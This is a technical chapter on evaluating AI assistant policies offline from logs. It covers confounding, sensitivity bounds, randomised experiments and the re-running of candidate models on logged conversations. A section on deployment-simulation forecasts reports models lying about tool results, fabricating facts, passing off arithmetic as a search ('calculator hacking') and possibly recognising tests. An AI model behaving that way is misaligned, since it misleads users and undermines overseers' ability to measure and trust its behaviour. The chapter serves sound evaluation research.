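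A simulation by Narita and colleagues shows that a wrong extrapolation can look precise. The old policy always chose the same one of five actions in a given context, and each log had 50,000 cases. A linear outcome model had an average error of 0.342, but its estimates varied by only 0.012 from one log to the next, so an ordinary confidence interval would have been narrow and far from the true value. The boundary method had a typical error of less than 0.06, but the simulation favoured it because the differences between actions really were constant.

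Weaker assumptions can narrow the worst-case bounds without relying on a particular model. One such assumption is that humans do at least as well on less risky requests. The old assistant's escalations succeeded 70% of the time for requests with risk above 0.8 and 95% of the time for low-risk requests, so humans would succeed on 70% to 95% of the unsupported requests in between. Candidate A's value would then be between 0.86 and 0.885, above the old policy's 0.832.

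Khan and colleagues focus on smoothness, the assumption that the average outcome changes by at most L for each unit of distance between contexts. Suppose escalation succeeds 70% of the time at every score above 0.8, and the developer uses only those cases to bound the success rate at lower scores. With L = 1, the success rate can change by at most 10 percentage points for every 0.1 of risk score. The unsupported requests are 0.15 below the threshold on average, so their average success rate is between 55% and 85%, and A's value is between 0.845 and 0.875.

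The developer can then raise L until the conclusion changes. A still outperforms the old policy as long as L is below about 1.87, meaning that the success rate of escalation falls by less than 19 points for every 0.1 of risk score. Reviewers can judge whether such a steep fall is plausible. To compare whole conversations, the developer would first have to choose a measure of distance, which Khan and colleagues advise basing on knowledge of the subject.

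## When the old decision depended on something the logs leave out

Even when a log contains both decisions for every kind of request, an estimate based on it can be wrong, because the requests the old system escalated may differ from the ones it answered in ways nobody recorded. These differences are hidden confounders if they also affected the outcome.

Suppose that staff, not a coin toss, chose which high-risk requests in the running example to escalate. Their screen showed each customer's account history, which the log does not store, and they gave long-standing customers priority:

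| Account | High-risk requests | Escalated | Success rate if escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-standing | 1,000 | 600 | 0.90 |
| New | 1,000 | 400 | 0.40 |

The escalated requests include 540 + 160 = 700 successes, so the log looks the same as before. Weighting each escalated request by 2 again gives an estimate of 0.86 for candidate A, which escalates every high-risk request. But humans would resolve only 65% of the high-risk requests if they handled all 2,000, so A's true value is 0.85, and its gain over the old policy is 180 successes per 10,000 requests rather than the estimated 280. If the log included account history, the weights would be 1/0.6 for long-standing customers and 1/0.4 for new ones, and the estimate would be correct.

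No analysis of this log could find the error. The coin toss and the staff's choices produce the same 10,000 rows, so any method gives the same answer in both cases and is wrong in at least one. As with the missing risk label earlier, neither a larger log nor a more flexible model would help. The developer needs more information about each request, or some decisions that did not depend on the missing information.

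### How confounders get into AI logs

Users may choose which language model to use for reasons the logs leave out, a case Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) consider in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*. A reader who likes concise prose may pick a model known for it and then rate its summaries generously. In programming, a project's difficulty may affect both which assistant a developer chooses and whether the resulting code works.

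A fully automated logging policy looks safer, because software can only act on inputs it has. But this protects the estimate only if the log keeps all of those inputs and the analyst uses them. Suppose the old assistant ran a violence classifier on each message, used the score to decide whether to escalate, and then discarded the score. The message is still in the log, but a propensity model fitted to the text may not reproduce the score. (If the classifier still exists, the developer can simply run it again.)

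Engineers can also introduce confounding by dropping a logged feature that the old system used. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (Merkov, Rohde and colleagues, 2025) simulates a recommender that retrains every day on the previous day's log. For one day, the recommender chooses items using two features of each user. The team then drops the second feature to keep the system simple and trains the next model on that day's log without it. Because the second feature influenced both the recommendations and the clicks, the new model learns the wrong effects and the click rate falls. The click rate recovers a day later, once the training log comes from a system that ignored the feature.

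Waiting doesn't always help. When Merkov and colleagues ran the one-feature and two-feature versions side by side and trained both on their combined log, the one-feature version did worse throughout the test. Training it only on its own log fixed the problem but left it with less data. They describe a similar problem when separate teams build parts of one system and choose different inputs. An assistant whose safety filter and router come from different teams could easily have this problem too.

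If the old system drew its decisions at random, storing the probabilities it used is enough, because they already reflect every input, including the discarded ones. In the example, logging 0.6 or 0.4 for each escalated request would give the correct 0.85 without the account histories. Stored probabilities are less useful when the old system applied a fixed rule to the discarded input, because they are all 0 or 1 and overlap fails.

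### Why the usual checks pass

Jeunen and London (2023), in *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding*, studied the case where an analyst has no record of the user features that the old system used to choose recommendations. The analyst estimates each item's propensity by counting how often the system showed it, so checking the propensities against those counts cannot show whether they are correct.

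The average weight doesn't reveal the missing variable either. Jeunen and London prove that it is still 1 for every candidate the analyst could evaluate. An item's share of the log is its true propensity averaged over users, so dividing by that share makes the weights average 1 even though the individual weights are wrong. Earlier, the average weight for candidate A exposed a propensity model that ignored the risk label, but only because the label was still in the log and A's decisions depended on it. Here the log lacks the variable, so the analyst can't evaluate a candidate that depends on it.

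Jeunen and London simulated 2 million logged cases with two items and two groups of users, a majority and a minority. One item succeeds with 70% of users in each group. The other, a niche item, always succeeds with the minority and never with the majority. The old system usually shows each group the item that suits it. If, for example, the minority is 40% of users and the system shows each group the wrong item 10% of the time, weighting by the counted propensities estimates the niche item's success rate at 86%. Showing it to everyone would succeed only 40% of the time, so the analyst would pick the wrong item. With these numbers, the estimates favour the right item only if the old system makes the wrong choice for more than about 22% of users. Jeunen and London built this case to be severe. It shows that the bias can reverse a ranking without warning, but it doesn't show how large the bias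 usually is.

### How strong would a confounder have to be?

The developer cannot measure a hidden confounder but can use sensitivity analysis to work out how strong it would have to be to change the conclusion. A common version for weighted estimates is the *marginal sensitivity model*, which Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006.

The model uses odds, the probability of a decision divided by the probability of not making it. Let p be the propensity given everything in the log, and p* the propensity given the hidden information as well. The model assumes that the hidden information changes the odds by at most a factor of L:

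1/L ≤ [p*/(1 − p*)] / [p/(1 − p)] ≤ L

If L is 1, there is no hidden confounding. In the example with account histories, the odds of escalation calculated from the log are 1, but they are actually 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 for long-standing customers and 0.4/0.6 = 0.67 for new ones, so L is 1.5.

The next step is to find the range of each weight. If the candidate always makes the logged decision, the weight is

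1/p = 1 + (1 − p)/p

The 1 counts the request itself. The second term is the number of similar requests that got a different decision and that this request has to represent. Only this second term is in doubt. It is one divided by the odds, so it too can be off by a factor of L in either direction:

1 + (1/L) × (1 − p)/p ≤ true weight ≤ 1 + L × (1 − p)/p

For candidate A and L = 2, the ranges are:

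| Logged request | Propensity | Usual weight | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk, answered | 0.95 | 1.053 | 1.026 | 1.105 |
| High-risk, escalated | 0.50 | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |

Frequent decisions are hardly affected, because each request represents few others. (If the candidate chooses at random, the developer multiplies both limits by its probability of the logged decision.)

To get the lowest possible value, the developer gives every success its lowest weight and every failure its highest, then computes the self-normalised estimate. The successes count as 7,020 + 1,050 = 8,070 and the failures as 840 + 900 = 1,740, so the estimate is 8,070/9,810, or 0.823. Reversing the weights gives the highest possible value, 9,660/10,890, or 0.887. If a hidden confounder could double or halve the odds of the old decision, A's value is between about 0.82 and 0.89. The old policy's value of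 0.832 is inside this range, so A could be slightly worse. Repeating the calculation for other values of L shows that A is certain to be better only when L is below about 1.7.

These limits do not account for sampling error. Dorn and Guo (2021), in *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing*, credit the method to Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya, who account for sampling error with a bootstrap. The analyst refits the propensities and recomputes both limits on each resampled log, then takes a low percentile of the lower limits and a high percentile of the upper ones. A larger log reduces the sampling error in each limit but does not narrow the gap between them.

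### Sharper bounds

The calculation so far is too pessimistic because it allows weights that contradict the log. The escalated high-risk requests must represent exactly 2,000 requests, so their true weights must average 2. The upper limit above uses weights that average 2.55.

Adding this condition for each kind of request gives narrower bounds. The success rate of high-risk escalations is lowest when the 300 failures get a weight of 3 and count as 900 of the 2,000 requests, which leaves 1,100 successes, or 55%. It is highest when the failures get a weight of 1.5 and count as 450, which leaves 1,550 successes, or 77.5%. The same calculation for answered low-risk requests gives 89.5% to 90.25%. Candidate A's value is then between 0.826 and 0.877, and its gain is certain up to an L of about 1.8.

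| L | Plain bounds for A | Sharper bounds for A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.860 | 0.860 |
| 1.5 | 0.840 to 0.876 | 0.843 to 0.871 |
| 2 | 0.823 to 0.887 | 0.826 to 0.877 |
| 3 | 0.791 to 0.901 | 0.805 to 0.883 |
| 6 | 0.713 to 0.926 | 0.782 to 0.888 |

Some of the plain limits are impossibly high. A's value would be only 0.894 even if its decision had succeeded on all 1,400 requests for which the old assistant decided differently.

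Checking the condition separately for each context is easy with two risk groups but not with whole conversations. Dorn and Guo proved that a single condition is enough. The analyst predicts a particular quantile of the outcome for each context, and requires the weighted average of those predictions to match their average over the whole log. For the upper limit with L = 2, the quantile is the value that the outcome falls below two-thirds of the time. The resulting bounds are *sharp*, meaning that the same data and the same L can't justify a narrower range. In large samples, poor quantile predictions make the bounds too wide, not too narrow.

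Dorn and Guo's guarantees for estimating the bounds assume a continuous outcome, such as a quality score. The formulas for the true bounds also hold for yes-or-no outcomes, so the hand calculation works. Coverage can also fall short in small samples. In one simulation with 500 cases, 90% intervals from a correctly specified model covered the whole range only 85% of the time.

The sharp bounds get narrower when the logged variables predict the outcome well, because little variation in the outcome is left for an unlogged confounder to explain. A developer who worries about confounding should therefore log good predictors of the outcome, even ones the old system ignored.

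If the old system applied a fixed rule to a score it then discarded, the true propensities are 0 or 1, and no finite L is large enough. The only safe range for A is then 0.754 to 0.894, which allows for any outcome on the 1,400 requests that A would have decided differently.

### Choosing L from the variables in the log

One way to judge whether L = 2 is large is to leave out a *logged* variable, refit the propensities, and see how much the odds change. Dorn and Guo did this in a study of 668 American workers, where union membership appeared to raise the logarithm of wages by 0.23. Unions may attract more skilled workers, and the data did not measure skill fully. With L = 2, the sharp 90% interval still excluded zero, but the plain one did not. Leaving out race changed the odds of membership by a factor of at most 1.4, and leaving out whether someone was a labourer changed them by at most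 1.9. Only leaving out whether someone lived in the South changed any worker's odds by a factor of 2 or more. Dorn and Guo concluded that the wage effect was fairly robust.

The running example does worse on this test. Without the risk label, the propensity of escalation is 0.14 for every request, and the odds are 0.163. The true odds for high-risk requests are 1, about six times as large. To allow for a hidden variable as influential as the risk label, L would have to be about 6, and A's value could then be as low as 0.78. There may be no such variable, since the risk label was presumably the main thing the old assistant used. The developer has to ask the people who built or operated the old system whether anything outside the log could have raised or lowered the odds of escalation by a factor of 1.8. The benchmark can help answer that question, but a hidden variable may affect the odds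 more than any logged one does.

The marginal sensitivity model limits only the link between the confounder and the decision. It lets the confounder predict the outcome as strongly as the logged data allow, which is often too cautious. In *Sensitivity of weighted least squares estimators to omitted variables*, Wainstein and Hazlett (2026) instead measure the confounder's strength by the share of the variation in the decision and the share of the variation in the outcome that it explains, both in the weighted data after accounting for the logged variables. An analyst can then ask whether a confounder twice as strong as account age, for example, would overturn the result.

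Wainstein and Hazlett's method works with any non-negative weights, including balancing weights. Good weights remove the correlation between the decision and the logged variables, so they measure a benchmark variable's strength with separate weights that leave that variable correlated with the decision. The method applies to a weighted regression that compares two decisions, such as escalating and answering, so it does not directly bound the value of a policy like A that makes different decisions in different contexts.

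### Comparing policies under confounding

A developer choosing between two policies may not need to know either policy's value precisely. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) presents a method that searches for the policy with the best worst-case improvement over a baseline, such as current practice. If no change is safe under the assumed amount of confounding, the method keeps the baseline.

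Kallus and Zhou tested their robust method on data from the Women's Health Initiative, which included an observational study and a randomised trial of hormone replacement therapy. The observational study suggested that the therapy reduced coronary heart disease by 40% to 50%. In the trial, researchers stopped the therapy early because the women receiving it had a dangerously high rate of heart disease. Kallus and Zhou built treatment policies from the observational data and checked them on the trial data, with partly simulated outcomes. Standard methods produced harmful policies, while the robust method improved on the baseline when it was set to allow for realistic confounding.

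The same reasoning suggests a safer version of candidate A, which escalates every high-risk request but leaves low-risk requests to the old rule. Escalating the high-risk requests brings A's benefit, while answering the 400 low-risk requests that the old assistant escalated slightly lowers the estimated value. The safer version has an estimated value of 0.862, and its gain is certain for any L below 2, compared with 1.8 for A.

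Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, point out that Kallus and Zhou's bounds are not sharp and require an unstable optimisation over weighted outcomes. They instead derive a direct formula that finds the worst-case average outcome of each decision in each context, then averages these using the candidate's probabilities. The formula allows more than two decisions, so it would suit an assistant that can answer, refuse or escalate. Their estimator also has the smallest possible large-sample variance for this bound.

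Uncertainty that affects both policies equally should cancel when we compare them. Candidate B escalates everything. With L = 2, its sharp bounds are 0.832 to 0.934, which overlap with A's bounds of 0.826 to 0.877.

Both policies escalate every high-risk request, so any error about those escalations affects both values equally. The comparison therefore depends only on low-risk requests, where B's advantage is between 0 and 0.063 of the total value. This makes B at least as good as A for any L up to 2, before counting the reviewers' time. Subtracting the two ranges gives a wider result, from 0.045 worse than A to 0.108 better, because it treats the shared error as if it could differ between the policies.

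Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding*, developed this cancellation for the selective labels problem, which arises, for example, in enrolling patients in a care programme. Cases that neither policy would select have unknown outcomes, but they cancel out when the policies are compared on measures such as accuracy. The method works with several assumptions about confounding, including the marginal sensitivity model.

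Guerdan and colleagues applied the method to about 48,000 synthetic records modelled on real patients. Doctors had decided whom to enrol using an algorithm's risk score and their own contact with the patient, which the data did not record. The proposed policy used the algorithm alone. The researchers compared how often each policy was right about the patients it turned away. With cancellation, the algorithm alone did worse in every group except white patients under 65, where the result was unclear. Separate bounds gave a clear result only for patients aged 65 and over. The researchers caution that synthetic data cannot show which policy is better in practice.

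### Adding a small randomised experiment

Randomisation removes the bias from a confounder, whereas bounds only indicate how large that bias could be. Jin and Syrgkanis show how to compare language models by combining a large confounded log with a small experiment that assigns models to users at random. They rerun the models on stored contexts to find out what each would have written, and use the experiment to estimate how users would have judged it.

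Let r(x, m) be the average outcome in the experiment when the context is x and the output is m. Then

value of a model = average of r(x, m) over contexts x and the outputs m that the model generates

This formula does not use the log. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that the experiment and the regenerated outputs are enough to determine each model's value, and that the log can only reduce the estimation error. They also say that without randomisation, no log is large enough to determine the values.

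Suppose half of all readers like concise summaries and rate them 0.9, while the rest rate them 0.5. The correct average is 0.7. If 80% of the people who chose a concise model like concise summaries, the model's average rating in the log is 0.82. The experiment is necessary because assigning models at random restores the even mix of readers.

The proof needs five assumptions:

1. The experiment assigns models at random.
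2. Re-running a model gives the same distribution of outputs as live use, and the experiment could have produced the same outputs.
3. The outcome means the same thing in the log, the experiment and later use, and depends in the same way on the context, the output and the user.
4. Once the context and model are fixed, the user's hidden traits do not affect the output. This restricts the method to single-round use.
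5. The experiment's contexts come from the population of interest.

The model must also affect the outcome only through its output, so the method would miss a user who gives up because a model is slow. The fourth assumption is the most restrictive for an assistant because, in a long conversation, impatient users write different follow-up messages, which change what the model writes next.

Jin and Syrgkanis then tested six ways of using the log. One benchmark had 48 news articles, summaries from 20 models, and scores from an AI judge. The task was to recommend the best model for each article. The table shows how much more value each method lost through its recommendations than the best method did, averaged over 48 settings:

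| Method | Excess loss |
|---|---|
| Fit one model to the log and experiment together | 4.8% |
| Use the log alone | 7.9% |
| Fit a model to the log, then correct it with the experiment | 7.9% |
| Use the experiment alone | 8.8% |
| Fit the log model's remaining errors to both sources | 24.0% |
| Learn features from the log, then fit them to the experiment | 77.6% |

The differences among the first four are small compared with the variation between runs. With 2,000 logged cases, the experiment alone lost 0.0170 with 20 labels and 0.0121 with 200, compared with 0.0128 for the best log-based method. The log alone did surprisingly well, which suggests that confounding seldom changed which model looked best in this benchmark. Under scoring that rewarded only excellent summaries, every method lost more, and the experiment alone beat both the log alone and the combined fit.

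The second benchmark used stored code patches for real software issues. Learning features from the log had been the worst method for summaries, but here it was among the best when the score depended mostly on qualities such as a patch's size. Methods that used logged outcomes did better once the weight on fixing the issue rose above about 0.25. In estimates of each summarisation model's value, a doubly robust correction reduced the typical error of the log-only method from 0.048 to 0.039 but raised that of the experiment-only method from 0.084 to 0.161, because a small experiment makes the correction noisy.

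In both benchmarks, Jin and Syrgkanis created the "log" and the "experiment" by resampling real outputs under their own rules. The results therefore don't show which method would work best on a real deployment log, and Jin and Syrgkanis recommend confirming any choice with a live randomised trial.

A developer could use this design to compare new models that write answers or refusals. It would not work for escalations, because nobody can regenerate what a human reviewer would have done. For candidate A, the experiment has to randomise the escalation itself, so that some high-risk requests reach reviewers for reasons unrelated to the customer's account history.

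## Running the candidate system on logged conversations

Weighting keeps the old system's decisions and changes how much each one counts. A developer can instead discard the logged decision, give the candidate the same context, and score its response. This requires neither propensities nor overlap, because the candidate produces its own responses. A hidden influence on the logged decision cannot bias the result, because that decision isn't used.

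### What a regenerated response can measure

Suppose the candidate is a new routing model that reads the whole conversation and chooses whether to answer or escalate. The developer can estimate how often it will escalate by running it on the 10,000 logged requests and counting, since nobody can tell this from its code. If it escalates 1,600 of the 2,000 high-risk requests and no others, the review team should expect 1,600 requests instead of 1,400. The same procedure works for anything a grader can judge from the response alone, such as whether an answer explains how to build a weapon.

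The count doesn't show how many of the 1,600 requests the reviewers would resolve, because that depends on how reviewers and users would respond to the new decisions, which never reached them. The later turns in the log don't show this either, because they follow the old decisions.

The developer can get these outcomes from the log by combining re-running with weighting. Re-running the old system can recover a missing propensity, which is the denominator of the weight, and re-running the candidate gives the numerator. One run of the candidate per request is enough. A request gets a weight of 1 divided by the propensity if the candidate repeats the logged decision, and 0 otherwise. These weights are right on average, so the plain estimate stays unbiased, and averaging over more runs makes it less noisy. If the routing model's choices among high-risk requests are effectively random, its estimated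 value will be about 0.848, the same as for the earlier rule that escalated 80% of them.

Detecting rare behaviour requires large logs. With 10,000 requests, the developer can measure the escalation rate to within a percentage point. But if the candidate gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 requests, there is a 37% chance that no such answer will appear.

### OpenAI's deployment simulation

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested how well re-running logged conversations predicts a model's behaviour after release. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four GPT-5-series deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. They picked user messages at random, deleted everything that came after them, and had the next model in the series write the reply. A grading model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour,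 such as hateful content and lying about tool results. After each release, the same grader checked real conversations with the new model.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. The researchers registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release and revised them afterwards with an improved method, before looking at the outcomes.

They first predicted whether each kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common, and compared re-running with OpenAI's existing tests, which consist of difficult prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. These tests cover nine categories of disallowed content. Over the three model changes, 13 of the 27 category rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Re-running predicted the right direction for 12 of the 13, and the difficult prompts for 7. Only re-running was right in the five cases where the methods differed. Three of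 those five concerned extremist content, where no model gave an unsafe response to the difficult prompts, so the prompts gave no basis for predicting a direction. With the smaller changes included, re-running was right for 20 of the 27 and the difficult prompts for 16.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The simplest alternative, predicting that every rate will stay the same, was hard to beat. For GPT-5.4, re-running the logged conversations scored better than this alternative in 11 of 20 categories, but did not beat it on the preregistered overall score (p = 0.66).

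That score measures how improbable each forecast made the observed counts, so common kinds of misbehaviour can dominate it. Three categories largely explain the result:

| Per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The success on lying about tools and the failure on fabricated facts almost cancelled each other out. Most of the remaining deficit came from calculator hacking, in which the model uses a browser tool to do arithmetic and presents it as a search. The forecast for this behavior was too low by a factor of 21, the largest error for GPT-5.4.

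Re-running came closer to the actual rate than a forecast of "no change" in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5. This comparison favors re-running, because a forecast of no change is always wrong by at least that factor in those categories, and a developer cannot know in advance which categories they will be. Still, re-running gave good warning that the rate of lying about tools would triple, and a forecast of no change can never warn of a problem.

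Using real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled as tests 5.1% of the re-run conversations, 5.4% of the real ones and at least 98.9% of those from traditional evaluations.

### Unrealistic re-running and changed conversations

A forecast can fail because re-running does not reproduce the live system, or because conversations change after the release. Williams and colleagues separated these errors by also re-running GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after its release. The total error is then a product:

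live rate / forecast = (live rate / re-run rate on new conversations) × (re-run rate on new conversations / forecast)

The first ratio compares the live model with its re-run copy on the same kind of conversation, so it measures the error from unrealistic re-running. The second compares the re-run copy's rates on new and old conversations, so it measures the effect of the change in conversations. Suppose the forecast is 10 per 100,000, re-running on new conversations gives 15, and the live rate is 30. Unrealistic re-running then accounts for a factor of 2 (30/15) and changed conversations for a factor of 1.5 (15/10). If one ratio is above 1 and the other below, they partly cancel, so the forecast can be accurate even if the re-running was unrealistic.

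For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mainly from unrealistic re-running. With perfect re-running, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was generating responses with different software than the live system used. They have since corrected this.

A developer can check for this problem before release by re-running the old system on its own logs and comparing the results with what it did originally. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a median error of 1.2-fold for GPT-5.5 on this check. To forecast the behaviour of its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI compared re-runs of both models. Errors that affect both re-runs equally cancel, as in a paired difference. OpenAI forecast a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns, and a fall of roughly 40% in disallowed mental-health responses.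 However, it could not fairly check its earlier GPT-5.5 forecasts because it had since changed its method too much. A team that wants to learn from its forecasts should keep the original version of its method until it has measured the live rates.

Agents are harder to re-run because their actions change files and other systems. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model imitate the tools, and a second model tried to tell the real run from the simulated one. When the imitating model had the original tool results, a copy of the code from the time and other aids, the second model mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to chance. Without the aids, it did so 11.6% of the time. OpenAI has continued to simulate internal coding work, and its *Safety overview*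 (2026) reports that on more than 54,000 tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

Old logs are less useful than recent ones. Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, and the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that errors on WildChat were about 37 times as large for the six categories most related to agents as for the others. Few people used ChatGPT as an agent when those conversations took place.

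### How users adapt to a new rule

Weighting and re-running both use the logged contexts unchanged, but people change what they write once a new rule is in place. GPT-5.4's conversations included users' replies to its earlier turns, so the 2.5-fold limit on the error from changed conversations covers some of this adaptation. However, OpenAI was replacing one model with a similar one, and a new refusal rule gives users a much stronger reason to change their behaviour.

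Some users will rephrase a request when the first response doesn't satisfy them. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) describes a user who was unhappy with a set of suggestions and sent the same request again with only the word "Best" added. Suppose a new rule refuses 1,000 requests that the old assistant answered. If 400 of the users rephrase and half of them then get an answer, the rule withholds 800 answers rather than 1,000. The assistant also receives 1,400 requests and refuses 1,200, so the refusal rate is 86%, not the 100% predicted by re-running the logged requests under the new rule.

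Other users will leave. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) describes how users either escalate or stop interacting when a system repeats a refusal word for word. People who leave for good also disappear from future logs, which can make the remaining users look more satisfied than the original group was.

Weighting captures part of this reaction, because the logged outcome of a refusal includes what the user did next. But these outcomes come from a system that only sometimes refused such requests. People who always get a refusal may learn to avoid the wording that triggers it, and the log has no examples of that.

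A single regenerated reply also doesn't show how the assistant behaves later in the conversation. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) examined 2,550 conversations about suicidal thoughts in which the user turned down suggestions to seek outside help and then changed the subject. After the change of subject, Gemini 3.7 Flash suggested outside help again in 99.3% of conversations and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 1.3%. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues did not find that simulating several turns meaningfully improved their estimates, but they were estimating averages over all traffic, and a rule for people in crisis affects only a small part of it.

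Finally, some users will probe the rule for weaknesses. If a candidate gives a harmful answer to 1% of attempts, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one. OpenAI therefore tests this separately, using automated attackers that adjust their strategy over several turns, and counts the model as successful only if it withstands every attempt (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026).

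### Correcting a grader with logged outcomes

When the outcome is a judgement of quality, a developer can have a model grade the regenerated responses and average the grades. Graders make mistakes, but logged responses that people have also judged can correct them. Let xⱼ and ãⱼ be the context and text of each of N regenerated responses, and let yᵢ be the human judgement of each of n logged responses aᵢ. If q is the grader's prediction, then

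estimate = (1/N) × Σ q(xⱼ, ãⱼ) + (1/n) × Σ wᵢ × [yᵢ − q(xᵢ, aᵢ)]

This is the doubly robust formula again, except that it averages the predictions over a sample of the decisions the candidate could make. The earlier version averaged over all of them, which is impossible when each decision is a whole text.

Suppose the grader overrates long answers by 0.10 and is right about short ones. The old model wrote long answers 40% of the time, so the grader overrates the logged answers by 0.04 on average. The new model writes long answers 80% of the time, so the grader overrates its answers by 0.08 on average. Its average grade is 0.93, so the true value is 0.85. Subtracting the unweighted logged error of 0.04 would give 0.89. Giving each logged long answer a weight of 0.80/0.40, or 2, and each short one a weight of 0.20/0.60, or 0.33, raises the correction to the right value of 0.08.

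The unweighted version is a form of *prediction-powered inference*, a general method for combining a few trusted labels with many model predictions. This version is biased whenever the grader's average error differs between the old and new responses.

### Weights without likelihoods

In practice, nobody knows that length is the only feature that matters, and likelihood ratios for whole responses are often unavailable or extremely unequal. If nearly all the weights in a sample are close to zero, the correction is too, and the grades stay almost uncorrected.

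*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) replaces the ratios with distances between texts. It converts each prompt and response into an embedding, then weights the human-judged responses so that, as a group, they resemble the regenerated ones as closely as possible. It measures the resemblance by optimal transport, the smallest total distance that the weight of one group would have to move to match the other. If nothing else constrains the weights, the best solution assigns each regenerated response's share of the weight to the nearest judged response. A judged response that is nearest to 30 of 1,000 regenerated ones would get 3% of the total. In practice, the method smooths the matching to make it faster to compute.

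They tested the method on public data in which people had compared pairs of responses. The task was to estimate how often people would prefer a model's response to an opponent's. A combination of small models, each with fewer than 15 billion parameters, did the grading. The table shows the average absolute error on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
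| Weighting alone, estimated ratios | 0.414 | 0.272 | 0.273 |
| Doubly robust, estimated ratios | 0.088 | 0.065 | 0.125 |
| Unweighted correction | 0.086 | 0.075 | 0.139 |
| OTROPE | 0.049 | 0.010 | 0.103 |
| One large grader, uncorrected | 0.153 | 0.228 | 0.159 |

OTROPE had the lowest error for all three models, but its advantage for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is uncertain because its error had a standard deviation of 0.077 over ten runs. The choice of embedding also affects accuracy. When Xiang and colleagues replaced the embedding with word counts, the ordinary doubly robust estimate for GPT-3.5 Turbo was as accurate as OTROPE, with an error of 0.006.

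The method assumes that the judged responses include examples similar to each kind of response the candidate writes, and that the grader makes similar errors on responses with similar embeddings. The second assumption could fail for refusals, because embeddings can miss a negation.

The guarantee also weakens quickly as the responses become more varied. Part of the error shrinks as n^(−1/d₀), where n is the number of human judgements and d₀ is roughly the number of independent ways the responses vary. If d₀ is 5, guaranteeing a tenfold reduction in that part takes 100,000 times as many judgements, compared with 100 times for an ordinary average. A very accurate grader avoids this problem because it leaves little to correct. The method handles only single responses so far. If the judgements come from users who chose their own model, the hidden confounders that Jin and Syrgkanis describe can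 still bias the correction.

### Simulating the later steps

A regenerated action can take an agent to a web page that the log doesn't contain, so the developer needs to predict what happens next. Liu and colleagues train a *world model* on logged episodes to do this. The candidate takes an action, the world model generates a compressed representation of the next page, and the candidate acts again. Another component predicts the reward at each step, and the estimated policy value is the average total reward over many simulated episodes.

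Across the six comparisons, the world model's estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.82 with the true scores and never fell below 0.67, while self-normalised weighting averaged 0.48. But the comparisons were between versions of an agent that acted at random more or less often, which are probably easier to tell apart than two competent candidates. The 95% interval for the world model's lowest correlation also ran from −0.91 to 1.

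Liu and colleagues point out that a good ranking does not show that the values are accurate, and that prediction errors can accumulate from step to step. The values are also suspect because the method steers the simulation towards pages where the candidate's later actions are likely, while a real website responds only to what the agent has done so far. The candidate must read the compressed pages directly, so the method does not suit a model that the developer can access only through a provider's interface.

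For an assistant, the world model would have to predict what users write, which Liu and colleagues did not test. The model could learn how people react to refusals only from refusals in the log. If the old assistant never refused a certain kind of request, the simulated reactions to such a refusal would be guesses.

### Asking a model for the missing outcomes

A language model can also predict the outcome of a decision that the old system didn't make. In *APRIL*, Mandyam, Limaye and colleagues (2025) tried this on hospital records of patients who received potassium or sodium. They gave a language model a patient's condition and a dose the patient had not received, and asked what a later blood test would have shown. A fixed formula turned the predicted result into an outcome score. The researchers then fitted an outcome model to both the real and predicted outcomes.

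The predictions helped most where overlap was poor. When the researchers used records of low-dose patients to evaluate the treatment of high-dose patients, the best predictions reduced the error by 83% for potassium and 49% for sodium. Where the old and new policies were nearly the same, the error was already small. The benefit levelled off at around 700 predictions for potassium and 500 for sodium. Combining predictions from two models did no better than using the better model alone.

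Blood potassium after a known dose is far easier to predict than a person's reaction to a refusal. Mandyam and colleagues also used the outcome model alone, without using weighted residuals to correct it.

In the earlier log where the old assistant never escalated 1,000 of the high-risk requests, candidate A was better only if humans would have resolved more than 42% of those requests. If a language model predicts that they would have resolved 60%, the estimate for A is 0.85, but A is actually worse if that prediction is more than 18 percentage points too high. The developer should first test the model by having it predict the outcomes of escalations that are in the log. Accurate predictions would be some reason to trust the 60% figure, but the model could still be less accurate for the requests that the old assistant never escalated.

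### Choosing between weighting and re-running

| Question | Method |
|---|---|
| How often will the candidate refuse, escalate or write something disallowed? | Re-running |
| Will a new rule for choosing between existing answers and human review resolve more requests? | Weighting |
| What is the value of a routing model whose probabilities nobody knows? | Both: re-run the candidate for the numerators and use logged outcomes |
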